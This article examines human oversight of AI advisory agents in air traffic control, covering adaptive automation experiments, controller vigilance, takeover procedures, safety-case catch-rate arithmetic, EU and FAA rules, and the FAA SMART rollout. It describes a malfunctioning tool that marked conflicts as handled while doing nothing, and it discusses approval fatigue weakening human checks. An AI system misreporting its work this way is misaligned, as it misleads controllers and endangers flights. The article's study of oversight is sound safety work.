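Good advice and enough time do little to help a controller who has stopped paying attention. One way to keep the controller attentive is to hand back some of the agent's work during the shift. The most ambitious systems try to do this only when sensor data suggest the controller needs it.

### Adaptive automation

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work according to the operator's state or the demands of the task. When the controller's state is the trigger, the system works as a loop, rather like a thermostat:

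1. Sensors record something related to the controller's state, such as brain activity.
2. Software turns the recording into a score and compares it with a threshold.
3. If the controller seems inattentive, the agent hands over some of its work. If the controller seems alert, the agent takes the work back.
4. The sensors record what happens next, and the loop repeats.

Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested such a loop on fourteen Italian controllers (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). Each controller worked two 45-minute simulations of traffic around Munich airport, each with about a hundred aircraft. The software resolved conflicts, and its arrival manager worked out instructions and sent them to arriving aircraft. The researchers told the controllers to step in only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation.

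In one simulation the automation stayed at this high level throughout. In the other it could drop to a lower level, at which controllers had to accept each new aircraft by hand and deal with conflicts and late arrivals themselves. The screen highlighted aircraft that needed attention, including any that had flown 1.5 nautical miles since the controller last looked at them. The sector also became larger, and questions about the traffic appeared on the screen.

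The switching depended only on brain activity, not on the eye tracker that controlled the highlighting. Before the experiment, each controller watched traffic for 15 minutes while wearing 15 electrodes. The researchers assumed that he was alert in the first five minutes and inattentive in the last five, and they trained a program to tell the two periods apart. During the experiment, the program scored his vigilance, with 0 for low and 1 for high. Every five minutes, the system used his recent scores to set the level of automation.

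Between the first and last five minutes, the average vigilance score fell by 49.9 percent with fixed automation and by 21.4 percent with adaptive automation. The program classed controllers as having low vigilance 60 percent of the time with fixed automation and 39 percent with adaptive automation. Controllers also looked at new aircraft slightly sooner with adaptive automation. Their own ratings of workload and mind wandering did not differ significantly.

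These results are weaker evidence than they appear, because the score that switched the automation level was also the main measure of whether the switching worked. A controller who is accepting aircraft and giving clearances may produce different brain signals from one who is only watching, without being better at noticing an error. The eye-tracking result is more independent of that score, but at the lower automation level controllers had to accept each new aircraft, which gave them a reason to look at it sooner.

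Di Flumeri and colleagues write in their abstract that performance measures confirmed the benefit, but they later explain that they couldn't measure performance because the high level of automation required no manual actions. The simulations contained a few conflicts, but the paper doesn't report who noticed them.

The experiment also lacked a comparison with automation that switched at random. Di Flumeri and colleagues expect that random switching would also help, but less. A stricter test would pair controllers and give one the same sequence of switches that the other's brain signals had triggered. Both would then do the same amount of manual work, so any difference would come from the timing. Until someone runs that test, the evidence suggests that giving controllers work keeps them more engaged, but it doesn't show that the system needs to read their brain activity.

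### Problems with sensing the controller's state

*Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020) reports that brain signals distinguished high from low vigilance in professional controllers with up to 84 percent accuracy. The team first tested students, who pressed a key whenever a red circle appeared and performed worse as their vigilance fell. So the signals have some connection with behaviour, though noticing a red circle is much easier than noticing a plausible but unsafe clearance.

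A system that detects inattention with 84 percent accuracy would still raise many false alarms. Suppose it is equally accurate with alert and inattentive controllers, and a controller is inattentive at 10 of 100 checks. The system would detect about 8 of those 10 lapses but also raise about 14 false alarms at the other 90 checks, so nearly two-thirds of its alarms would be false.

Extra work may do an alert controller little harm in light traffic, but in heavy traffic it could overload them. Aich and colleagues found that existing systems can't reliably tell an overloaded controller from a disengaged one. *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* (Aricò, Borghini and colleagues, 2016) used workload as the trigger instead. A designer who wanted to guard against both overload and disengagement would need to measure both and have a rule for when the measures disagree.

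The loop can also react too slowly. If a controller's attention slips just after one of the five-minute checks, the system won't respond until the next one, almost five minutes later. The head-on conflict described earlier left the controller only 48 seconds. Adaptive automation might make lapses less common, but it can't be relied on to end one in time to prevent a particular error.

When the system does respond, it gives work to a controller it has just classed as inattentive. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a paper on automated driving, describes vehicles that similarly switch off their automation when they detect an inattentive driver. It also proposes that automation hand over only when its own reliability seems lower than the human's. By that standard, an inattentive controller is the wrong person to receive an urgent conflict. The agent could instead hand over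 flights that are just entering the sector and have no conflict expected for several minutes. The controller would then take on each of these flights at first contact, when controllers find most conflicts anyway.

Drivers have also fooled sensors by placing objects on the steering wheel so that the car registers a hand. Brain signals are harder to fake, but controllers would have to wear electrodes at work and might object to their employer recording their brain activity. Sebastiani and colleagues found that two electrodes were only slightly less accurate than a larger set. Using two would make the equipment less of a nuisance but wouldn't resolve the privacy objection. Asking controllers how they feel is less intrusive, but ratings of trust and fatigue predicted students' responses in one Australian experiment but not in the next.

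### Eight minutes with a faulty tool

Borghini, Latrach and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, analysed the brain activity of 17 controllers in Toulouse, recorded while they worked in dense traffic for eight minutes with advanced tools, eight without them and eight with tools that malfunctioned. In the first phase, software resolved conflicts by slightly changing the speed of the aircraft. In the last, it marked conflicts as being handled but did nothing about them. A supervisor of an advisory agent might well face such a malfunction, although the study didn't test adaptive automation, because the phases followed a timetable.

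Ratings of the controllers' work, both their own and those of expert observers, did not differ significantly between the phases, and neither did the researchers' measure of brain activity. Borghini and colleagues suggest that controllers try to do their best whatever the situation. However, they don't report how many controllers noticed the malfunctions or how quickly. Everyone also worked through the phases in the same order, so practice could have hidden a decline. Eight minutes is probably too short for a controller to come to depend on a tool, and these controllers had just spent eight minutes working without it.

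The researchers found a correlation of 0.5 between brain activity and their overall measure of performance. But they calculated that measure by dividing the expert's rating by the controller's own, then dividing the result by the time the controller took to answer a pop-up question. Suppose two controllers answer equally fast. One gets 2 out of 5 from the expert and gives themselves 1, while the other gets 5 from both. The first controller scores twice as high. A system that learned to recognise high scores therefore wouldn't necessarily recognise good control.

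### Giving work back without sensors

Manual work could also be scheduled, which doesn't require electrodes. For example, the controller might handle all newly arriving flights for fifteen minutes in every hour. Controllers would regularly practise finding and solving conflicts, and they could prepare because they would know when each period was coming. During these periods the controller and the agent would share the sector, so the designer would have to deal with conflicts between their flights. If traffic is never light enough for such a period, the controller couldn't take over from a failed agent either.

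Controllers could also decide when to do more of the work manually. The National Research Council called this adaptable automation and recommended considering it wherever software takes over a large share of the decisions. The council expected it to help with workload, complacency and manual skill. But controllers are poor judges of their own awareness, so those who most need a period of manual work may not ask for one.

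The council also recommended that controllers issue a clearance themselves, by hand or by voice, when the software suggests a single preferred action. It argued that this would encourage them to review the clearance before sending it. However, a controller can presumably read a recommendation aloud without thinking about it, and the extra step would add a few seconds to each clearance.

Another option is to leave some of the planning to the controller. For instance, the controller could decide the order in which several climbing flights pass through a busy level, and the agent could work out the clearances. The controller could then compare each clearance with an existing plan, and should more easily notice one that didn't fit. This would probably be better than the on-screen questions in the Munich simulations, which add work and might interrupt the controller at a bad time. Neither method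 has been shown to help controllers catch wrong advice.

Shorter periods at the radar are the simplest remedy. Sebastiani and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's detection of targets fell by 15 percent over 30 minutes of a monotonous task, and all the misses in Thackray and Touchstone's two-hour experiment came in the last half-hour. But each change of controller requires a briefing, and the new controller starts with an incomplete picture of the traffic. If a briefing takes two minutes, briefings take up less than 2 percent of the time when controllers change every two hours, and almost 7 percent when they change every half-hour. The new controller's picture probably stays incomplete after the briefing ends, so very short periods could do more harm than good.

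### Active and passive controllers

Controllers differ widely in how they use the same automation when they have a choice. *Transitioning Resolution Responsibility between the Controller and Automation Team in Simulated NextGen* (Cabrall, Gomez and colleagues, 2013) reports this for five certified controllers in a NASA simulation with about twice the normal traffic. As in NASA's 2010 simulation, the software sent its solutions without the controller's approval unless they were too drastic. It could display a conflict ten minutes ahead but didn't send a solution until eight minutes ahead, so controllers could act first. They could also block the software from instructing a particular aircraft.

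The most active controller, in sector 38, often gave instructions before the software had started working on a conflict, or before there was a conflict. He was also the controller who most often barred the software from instructing aircraft. The most passive controller, in sector 49, let the software solve most conflicts and never rated the workload above 2 out of 6.

The two controllers differed in how much they trusted the software. The active controller wrote that he didn't always trust its solutions and never liked its emergency turns. The passive controller credited every tool with either reducing workload or increasing awareness.

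The controller of Sector 49 also had more time and space for each flight, and few of the aircraft there were climbing or descending. Sector 38 was narrower and had a larger share of climbing and descending aircraft, which the software handled less well. The software's emergency function could only turn aircraft, so controllers had to step in early when they preferred to stop a climb, as they often did.

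Differences in traffic don't fully explain how active each controller was. The controller of the sector with the largest share of climbing and descending aircraft was less active than the controller of sector 38. Another controller criticised several of the software's decisions but still left most of the work to it. He sat beside the passive controller and apart from the others, and Cabrall and colleagues suggest that the seating may have influenced him. Each controller stayed in one sector throughout the experiment, so the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the person from that of the traffic.

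The active controller evidently kept searching for conflicts. He said he had enough time for his hardest one only because "I saw the potential loss of separation before the computer". Cabrall and colleagues didn't measure awareness, so we don't know whether he would also have been better at catching the software's mistakes. The losses of separation don't show which style worked better, since the only two came from faults in how the researchers ran the simulation.

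The records that showed these differences would be easy to collect during normal operations. A supervisor could count how often each controller gives a clearance before the agent recommends one, and how often they change its advice. A falling count might be an early sign of passivity, as long as the supervisor compares controllers who work the same sector in similar traffic.

### Taking over from a failed agent

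Some failures are obvious, such as when recommendations stop appearing. Others resemble the malfunction in Toulouse, where the tool went on marking conflicts as handled. In that case the controller first has to decide that the agent can't be trusted, and then has to look again at every pair of aircraft it had apparently dealt with. A sensible takeover would go like this:

1. **Stop new traffic.** The coordinating controller asks neighbouring sectors to hold back flights that haven't entered yet. The controller stops the agent from sending anything further.
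2. **Secure the most urgent pairs.** The controller separates the aircraft with the least time left, preferably by changing a level, and doesn't look for the most efficient solution.
3. **Rebuild the picture of the whole sector.** The controller goes through every flight, checks where it is and what it has been cleared to do, and asks the pilot if there is any doubt.
4. **Resume normal flow.** Neighbouring sectors send flights again, a few at a time, once the controller can say which conflicts are coming next.

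This order comes from reasoning about time, not from an experiment. A controller who has lost the picture may have to compare every aircraft with every other, and the number of pairs rises faster than the number of aircraft:

pairs = aircraft × (aircraft − 1) ÷ 2

Suppose it takes one second to rule out a pair by comparing heights, and one pair in ten needs another ten seconds. The average is then two seconds per pair.

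| Aircraft in the sector | Pairs | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 56 seconds |
| 15 | 105 | 3 minutes 30 seconds |
| 30 | 435 | 14 minutes 30 seconds |

The checking speeds are invented, and a real controller could skip pairs of aircraft on opposite sides of the sector. But the table shows why new traffic has to stop. With 15 aircraft already present, each arrival adds 15 pairs to check, which takes 30 seconds. If one aircraft arrives every minute, the controller spends half the time on arrivals and takes about twice as long to check the rest.

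It also shows why the urgent pairs can't wait for a full search. The two head-on aircraft described earlier would lose separation after 131 seconds, when a controller with 15 aircraft would be less than two-thirds of the way through the search. So the controller needs the conflict alerts to find these pairs, even when the agent fails. Stopping the northbound flight's climb at 34,000 feet is the right sort of solution at this stage because the controller can then leave both aircraft alone for several minutes.

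To rebuild the picture, the controller has to do more than check pairs of aircraft. If the agent has turned a flight off its route, someone has to turn it back, and the controller may not know this. A controller coming on duty learns about such flights in the handover briefing, but a failed agent can't give one. The system could instead keep a current list of flights that are off their routes or still carrying out a clearance. The list should come from the radar and the record of clearances sent, because a list compiled by the agent could repeat its mistakes.

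Even a short interruption can disturb a controller's awareness. In *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had 44 new graduates guide simulated aircraft to land. Half were interrupted for about 15 seconds to take a phone call and pass on a message. The interrupted group later rated their awareness at 73 on average, and the uninterrupted group at 86. In a second experiment with the same task, graduates' ratings averaged 72 after a phone call and 50 after a visual puzzle.

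These are self-ratings from people not yet working as controllers. They come from SART, which mixes awareness with workload, so an interruption could lower the score merely by making the task feel harder. Still, the difference between the call and the puzzle gives some reason to announce an agent's failure with a sound or a spoken message rather than a window the controller has to read. It also makes sense for the coordinating controller to make the phone calls to other sectors.

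Zhou and colleagues did not measure how long awareness took to return, and neither the Toulouse nor the Munich experiment provides a figure. In ordinary traffic a controller would probably need at least a minute or two, since a relieving controller takes that long when briefed by someone who has the picture. Without that help, several minutes seems a safer assumption. The National Research Council expected recovery times to vary with the person, help from the team, the complexity of the airspace and the familiarity of the emergency procedures.

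Testers could measure how long controllers in a particular sector take to regain the picture by making the agent fail without warning and then asking them about the traffic. They should question separate groups of controllers after one, three and five minutes, because an early question would help the same person answer a later one. Controllers have regained the picture when their answers are as good as those of controllers who have been working the same traffic by hand.

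If a sector holds 30 aircraft because the agent can handle that many, no procedure is likely to let one controller take over in time. The sectors in the NASA simulation held more than that at their busiest. With that much traffic, other software would have to keep the aircraft apart until enough had left, or the sector would have to accept fewer flights in the first place.

### Training for failure

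A controller who has regained situational awareness still needs the skills to take over. The National Research Council expected manual skills to fade under heavy automation and called for regular training in the skills a takeover requires, including any that controllers never use in ordinary work. It also recommended designing systems so that recovery doesn't depend on skills that are likely to fade.

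Keeping the takeover simple makes it possible to follow both recommendations. Stopping a climb or assigning a safe level is easier to practise, and probably easier to remember, than steering a dozen aircraft through a crowded sector with small turns. Training should include full takeovers in traffic as heavy as the controller will face, since a controller who can handle light traffic by hand may not be able to handle a full sector.

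The council was giving expert advice and did not say how often controllers should train. An air traffic service could test controllers without the agent at different intervals after training to find out when their performance usually drops, then schedule the next session before that point. Controllers who have always worked with an agent would first need to learn to control traffic by hand, because a refresher course can't restore skills they never had.

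Controllers also need practice in noticing that the agent is wrong. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing an aid's failures helps in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults that the aid missed, while the rest were only told that it might fail. Those who had experienced the misses relied less on the alarms afterwards and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis, and they checked the diagnoses no more carefully.

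For an air traffic controller, a missed alarm corresponds to a conflict the agent overlooks, and a wrong diagnosis corresponds to a bad recommendation. Practising with missed conflicts may therefore do little to prepare controllers for bad recommendations. The study had only 24 participants, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected, but assuming there was one would be risky, so training should include both kinds of error.

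Experiencing a failure of the agent in training might reduce controllers' delay when it first fails in service. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey varied how long people worked with an aid before it failed, and whether the failure was their first or second. Failures affected trust, complacency and automation bias more than correct recommendations did. This fits the results of Thackray and Touchstone, whose students with an aid had almost caught up with those without one by the second failure. It is unknown whether the effect of a training failure would last through months of good advice, and too many failures in training could teach controllers to reject sound recommendations.

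Since experience of missed alarms didn't stop people from following wrong diagnoses, controllers probably need to practise checking the agent's advice. For every recommended turn, they could learn to ask which aircraft will be closest on the new heading, and for every climb, what happens if the aircraft climbs slowly. Instructors should vary the agent's errors so that trainees learn to make the checks, not just to recognise a few familiar faults. To test the training, researchers could wait several months, give trainees a kind of bad advice they have never seen, and compare their responses with those of a group who were only warned that the agent can be wrong.

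## Deciding how much to rely on the controller as a safeguard

Before an advisory agent goes into service, someone has to decide whether it is safe enough. The decision usually rests on a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Its authors set out what could go wrong and give each safeguard credit for the share of dangerous events it should stop. For a controller who checks the agent's advice, the calculation is short:

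remaining risk = rate of dangerous advice × share the controller misses

Suppose an agent gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 recommendations and the controller catches 90 percent of it. Dangerous advice then gets past the controller once in 100,000 recommendations. If developers make the agent ten times more reliable and the controller still catches 90 percent, that rate falls to one in a million. But controllers who rarely see an error check less. If the controller now catches only 50 percent, the rate is one in 200,000, so the system is only twice as safe as before even though the agent is ten times more reliable.

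These figures are invented, but they show how much can depend on the catch rate. An air traffic service with 100 sectors, each open 5,000 hours a year and receiving 40 recommendations an hour, handles 20 million recommendations a year. Its controllers would approve 200 dangerous ones a year with the original agent and 100 with the improved one. If the service used the improved agent to handle more traffic, and the number of recommendations doubled, controllers would again approve 200 dangerous ones a year.

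In this example, the improved agent can't increase the risk per recommendation, because even controllers who caught none of its errors would let through only one per 100,000 recommendations. But if controllers had caught 99 percent of the first agent's errors, the risk would have been one in a million, and switching to the improved agent would raise it to five in a million if their catch rate again fell to 50 percent.

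### Why the two rates are linked

People check software less when it is reliable. The errors left in a better agent are also probably harder to see, because developers find and fix the obvious ones first. The NATS agent Hawk, for example, still failed to ensure separation after its planning and coordination had improved, and a supervisor could easily overlook that kind of error.

Complex traffic can also make the agent and the controller less reliable at the same time. Suppose one in ten recommendations concerns complex traffic, and the agent's advice is dangerous once in 2,000 recommendations there and once in 18,000 in simple traffic. Overall, the agent gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 recommendations, and half of that advice comes in complex traffic. Suppose also that controllers catch 95 percent of these errors in simple traffic but only 45 percent in complex traffic.

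A tester who planted errors in proportion to the traffic would measure a catch rate of 90 percent:

0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 45 = 90

But the agent's real errors are split evenly between the two kinds of traffic, so controllers would catch only 70 percent of them. The remaining risk would be 3 in 100,000, three times the figure in the safety case. Testers therefore need to plant errors where the agent is likely to make them.

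The measured catch rate is also uncertain. If controllers catch 54 of 60 independent planted errors, the best estimate is 90 percent, but the true rate could be as low as about 81 percent. A cautious approver would use the lower rate, which would leave a remaining risk of about 1 in 53,000 with the original agent.

Controllers can also replace good advice with something worse. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. The most demanding version of their test also includes the risks that human intervention adds. Suppose controllers reject 5 percent of good recommendations, and one in 5,000 of their replacements is dangerous. That adds 1 in 100,000 to the risk, as much as the original agent's uncaught errors. A safety case that counts only the errors controllers catch would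 miss this added risk.

### Conflict alerts and collision avoidance

A conflict alert can catch a dangerous clearance that the agent recommended and the controller accepted as safe. The alert works from the aircraft's tracks, so it doesn't repeat a mistake in the agent's reasoning. But if the alert and the agent use the same faulty position data, both may miss the conflict.

An alert only warns, so the controller who missed the error now has to solve the conflict, often with about two minutes left. In the head-on example, that left little time to order a turn and none for a slow climb. Controllers also discount many alerts. If an alert led to a timely correction in 80 percent of cases, it would cut a risk of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 1,000,000. If controllers who have lost the picture respond in time only a third of the time, the risk is about 1 in 300,000.

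An approver can easily count the alert twice. Suppose controllers in a trial corrected 70 of 100 planted errors unprompted and another 20 after an alert, for a combined catch rate of 90 percent. An approver who then lowered the remaining 10 percent to account for the alert would be counting on it to stop errors it had already failed to stop.

Airborne collision avoidance is more independent because each aircraft's equipment gets its data directly from the transponders of nearby aircraft, without using ground radar, the agent or the controller. If there is a risk of collision, the equipment instructs the pilots to climb or descend, typically 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. The aircraft may already have lost separation by then, so the equipment lowers the risk of collision but does little to keep aircraft 5 miles apart. It also needs working transponders and pilots who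 follow its instructions.

A late correction from the controller can interfere with an aircraft's onboard collision-avoidance system. In July 2002, an airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The controller was covering two workstations that night, and technicians had taken the visual conflict alert out of service for maintenance. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the airliner's crew to descend. The onboard systems instructed the airliner's crew to climb and the cargo jet's crew to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. Pilots now have to follow the onboard system when it disagrees with the controller.

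ICAO's procedures require controllers to separate aircraft that have collision avoidance equipment exactly as they would separate aircraft without it. An air traffic service therefore shouldn't use this equipment to justify a weaker check on the agent's advice.

### Evidence an approver should ask for

An approver should start by assuming that the controller catches none of the agent's errors. If the agent would still be safe enough, the human check is an extra layer of protection. Otherwise, the approval depends on controllers catching errors, and the applicant needs to show that they do.

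| What the approver needs to know | Useful evidence | Evidence that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| How often the agent is wrong | Rates for missed conflicts, unsafe advice and advice without a margin, including in heavy traffic and bad weather | One accuracy figure for all traffic |
| How many errors controllers correct in time | Failure trials with working controllers, with first failures reported separately and the uncertainty stated | Controllers' trust in the agent |
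| What the agent changes | The same traffic handled without the agent | Results only with the agent |
| What the alerts contribute | A record of what prompted each correction | A total that includes corrections after an alert |
| Whether the controller can take over | Timed takeovers in the heaviest traffic the sector will accept | A written emergency procedure |
| Whether the check will last | Repeat trials after months of use, and agreed limits at which the agent's role shrinks | Results from the first week |

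Testers rarely have enough controllers to establish a very high catch rate, so an applicant who needs one should improve the agent or limit its use instead. For example, the agent could advise only on conflicts it finds several minutes ahead.

Gaube and colleagues tried out a template for documenting oversight on four cases, one of them air traffic control. Their general conditions for effective oversight help explain why a controller might miss a particular error. In the slow-climb example, the controller must have information on the possible rates of climb, notice it, and understand that the clearance leaves no margin. The controller also needs the authority and skill to change the clearance, and a remedy that still works in the time left.

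The European Union's aviation safety agency recommends similar questions in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026). It advises authorities to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations, what the system should not be used for, and how the operator will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment.

### Signs that the check is weakening

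Once the agent is in use, the air traffic service can monitor how controllers handle its advice. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as opposed to the controller's real-time oversight of the agent. Safety staff look for patterns over weeks or months and can then change the software, the training or the way people work.

Near-total acceptance is the most obvious warning sign, but a good agent should produce it too. If one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous, a controller who rejected only the dangerous ones would accept 99.99 percent, and one who approved everything without checking would accept 100 percent. Their records would look almost the same for months. A lower acceptance rate isn't necessarily reassuring either, since controllers in the MUFASA project rejected almost a quarter of their own earlier solutions.

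Very short decision times are also ambiguous. A controller who approves a turn in two seconds may not have read the advice properly, or may have planned the same turn before the advice appeared. Long times don't prove careful checking either, because the controller may have been talking to another pilot. Comparing decision times for easy and difficult conflicts is more informative. A controller who checks the advice should usually need longer for a climb through busy traffic than for a turn with no other aircraft nearby, so equally short times for both would be worrying.

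Controllers may rarely change the advice because it is good, because the menu for changing it is awkward, or because they feel pressure to keep up. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting software's output quickly. An air traffic service that praised controllers for handling more flights could therefore cause the low rate of changes that its safety staff were watching for.

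*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. It is a position paper mainly about general-purpose AI agents, such as those that write code, and doesn't report an experiment with controllers. It also points to a danger in using approvals to train the next version of an agent. If controllers had approved bad clearances without thinking, this training would teach the agent to repeat them.

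All three signs are more useful when tracked over time for the same controller, in the same sector and with similar traffic. Safety staff should then look at the advice itself. They could rerun a random sample of approved clearances with a slower climb or a late pilot response, and calculate the share that lead to a loss of separation. If that share rises while the acceptance rate stays the same, controllers are letting more marginal advice through. Regular simulator sessions with planted errors would test more directly how well controllers check the advice.

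The absence of incidents is much weaker evidence that controllers are catching errors. With the improved agent, a sector open for 5,000 hours a year would average one uncaught dangerous recommendation a year, with about a 37 percent chance of having none in a given year. If controllers stopped catching errors altogether, the average would double to two, but the chance of having none would still be about 14 percent.

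### Rules and guidance

EASA's levels for aviation AI differ from the two scales described earlier. Level 1 covers software that assists people, including with decisions, so an ordinary advisory agent belongs there. Level 2 covers software that makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight, such as an agent that sends clearances unless the controller vetoes them. Level 3 covers advanced automation with little or no human intervention in real time.

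Much of what EASA has published on these levels is guidance or a proposal. Its second concept paper, from March 2024, introduced guidance on Level 2 and "human-AI teaming". In June 2026 the agency released a proposed third issue, which also explores Level 3, with ten weeks for comment. EASA began the rulemaking in November 2025 by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, covering assurance, human factors and ethics. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these general specifications to individual fields of aviation.

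EASA says the November proposal responds to the EU AI Act. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when a system makes recommendations.

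The Act affects air traffic control mainly through other laws. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation to make the European Commission take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. Article 14 will therefore influence how Europe regulates advisory agents, but an air traffic service can't use it as a ready-made test for approving one.

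It would be a weak test in any case, because it doesn't specify what share of dangerous recommendations controllers must catch. Controllers can know about automation bias, have a button for rejecting advice and still miss most dangerous recommendations. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks, which describe what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

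EASA says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that a tool whose output they rely on without such verification should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. EASA's paper doesn't discuss whether a controller's approval counts as verification. Approval on sight clearly shouldn't count, and even a careful controller isn't checking independently if the display they use is based on the agent's own data.

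There is less guidance outside Europe. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and plans, but no standard for how well controllers must catch an agent's errors. ICAO's rule on collision avoidance limits the credit given to one later defence, but doesn't specify how much credit the controller should get.

### SMART and the promise that a human decides

On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART around Washington's three main airports. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes it as a planning layer that works alongside existing systems. It uses schedules, weather and airport capacity to predict congestion, and recommends routes and departure times. Traffic managers, who plan the flow of flights across many sectors, use it. Keeping aircraft apart remains the controllers' job, and SMART doesn't recommend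 clearances for it.

The government justifies SMART mainly on efficiency. WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* reported that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy promised fewer delays, less stress for controllers and cheaper travel. Phillip Buckendorf, who runs the developer, Air Space Intelligence, argued that traffic managers need better predictions than their old software can give. In KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, he said that "the machine never makes a decision" and that the traffic manager judges each recommendation.

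Critics objected mostly to how the FAA introduced the tool. The controllers' union said it had not been involved in designing, testing or implementing it, and so couldn't comment on how it would affect controllers. The union wasn't opposed to the idea in principle. In April its president, Nick Daniels, had said controllers lacked a system for managing the national airspace before the day begins, according to *FAA SMART airspace tool could demo in September*.

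In a letter dated 9 October, more than two dozen lawmakers asked the FAA to pause SMART. AVweb's *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool* reported that they wanted safety evaluations and training plans, and asked who would be responsible if a recommendation contributed to an incident. Days later, 23 House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate, worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*. Hallucination usually refers to generative AI, while Davis, in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?*, describes SMART as predictive. But predictive models can also be wrong, so the lawmakers' request for measurable standards of reliability applies to either kind.

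The FAA extended SMART to all 22 of its en-route centres on 10 November, 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Davis reports that officials said they had tested the tool in phases and trained employees first. On 13 November, a nationwide ground stop lasted almost five hours. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* attributes it to a telecommunications problem, which gives no reason to blame SMART. Two dozen House Democrats still cited the ground stop in a 24 November letter that questioned the expansion and described a "crisis of confidence".

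FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House hearing on 1 December that the agency was still validating SMART with airlines and had kept it apart from the systems controllers use to separate aircraft. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that he named no benchmarks when asked which ones showed the tool was ready to expand. Representative Rick Larsen replied that if controllers' procedures really hadn't changed, the aviation unions should be saying so too, but they were saying the opposite.

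The assurance that a human decides has some value, because people have to approve a recommendation before it takes effect and local facilities can refuse it. Traffic managers who plan hours ahead also have far more time to check than a controller with two aircraft converging. Because SMART doesn't choose clearances, the experiments on controllers who lose situational awareness don't apply to it directly. A poor plan could still send too many flights into one sector, and the controllers there would have to manage them.

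But the assurance doesn't show how often people would notice a bad recommendation. According to AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, specialists in Washington review SMART's output, the national command centre passes recommendations on, and local managers decide whether to use them. If people at all three stages checked independently and each caught 80 percent of bad recommendations, fewer than 1 in 100 would get through. If people at the second and third stages assumed that the first had checked, close to 1 in 5 could get through. Gaube and colleagues found a similar risk in a hiring case, where two people shared responsibility for oversight and each could leave it to the other.

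The results the FAA announced in November concern efficiency, so they don't show how well human reviewers catch SMART's bad recommendations. The FAA said SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, or between three and four a day, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. To judge the human check, an outsider would also need to know how many recommendations SMART made, how many its reviewers rejected and why, and how many planted errors they caught in tests.
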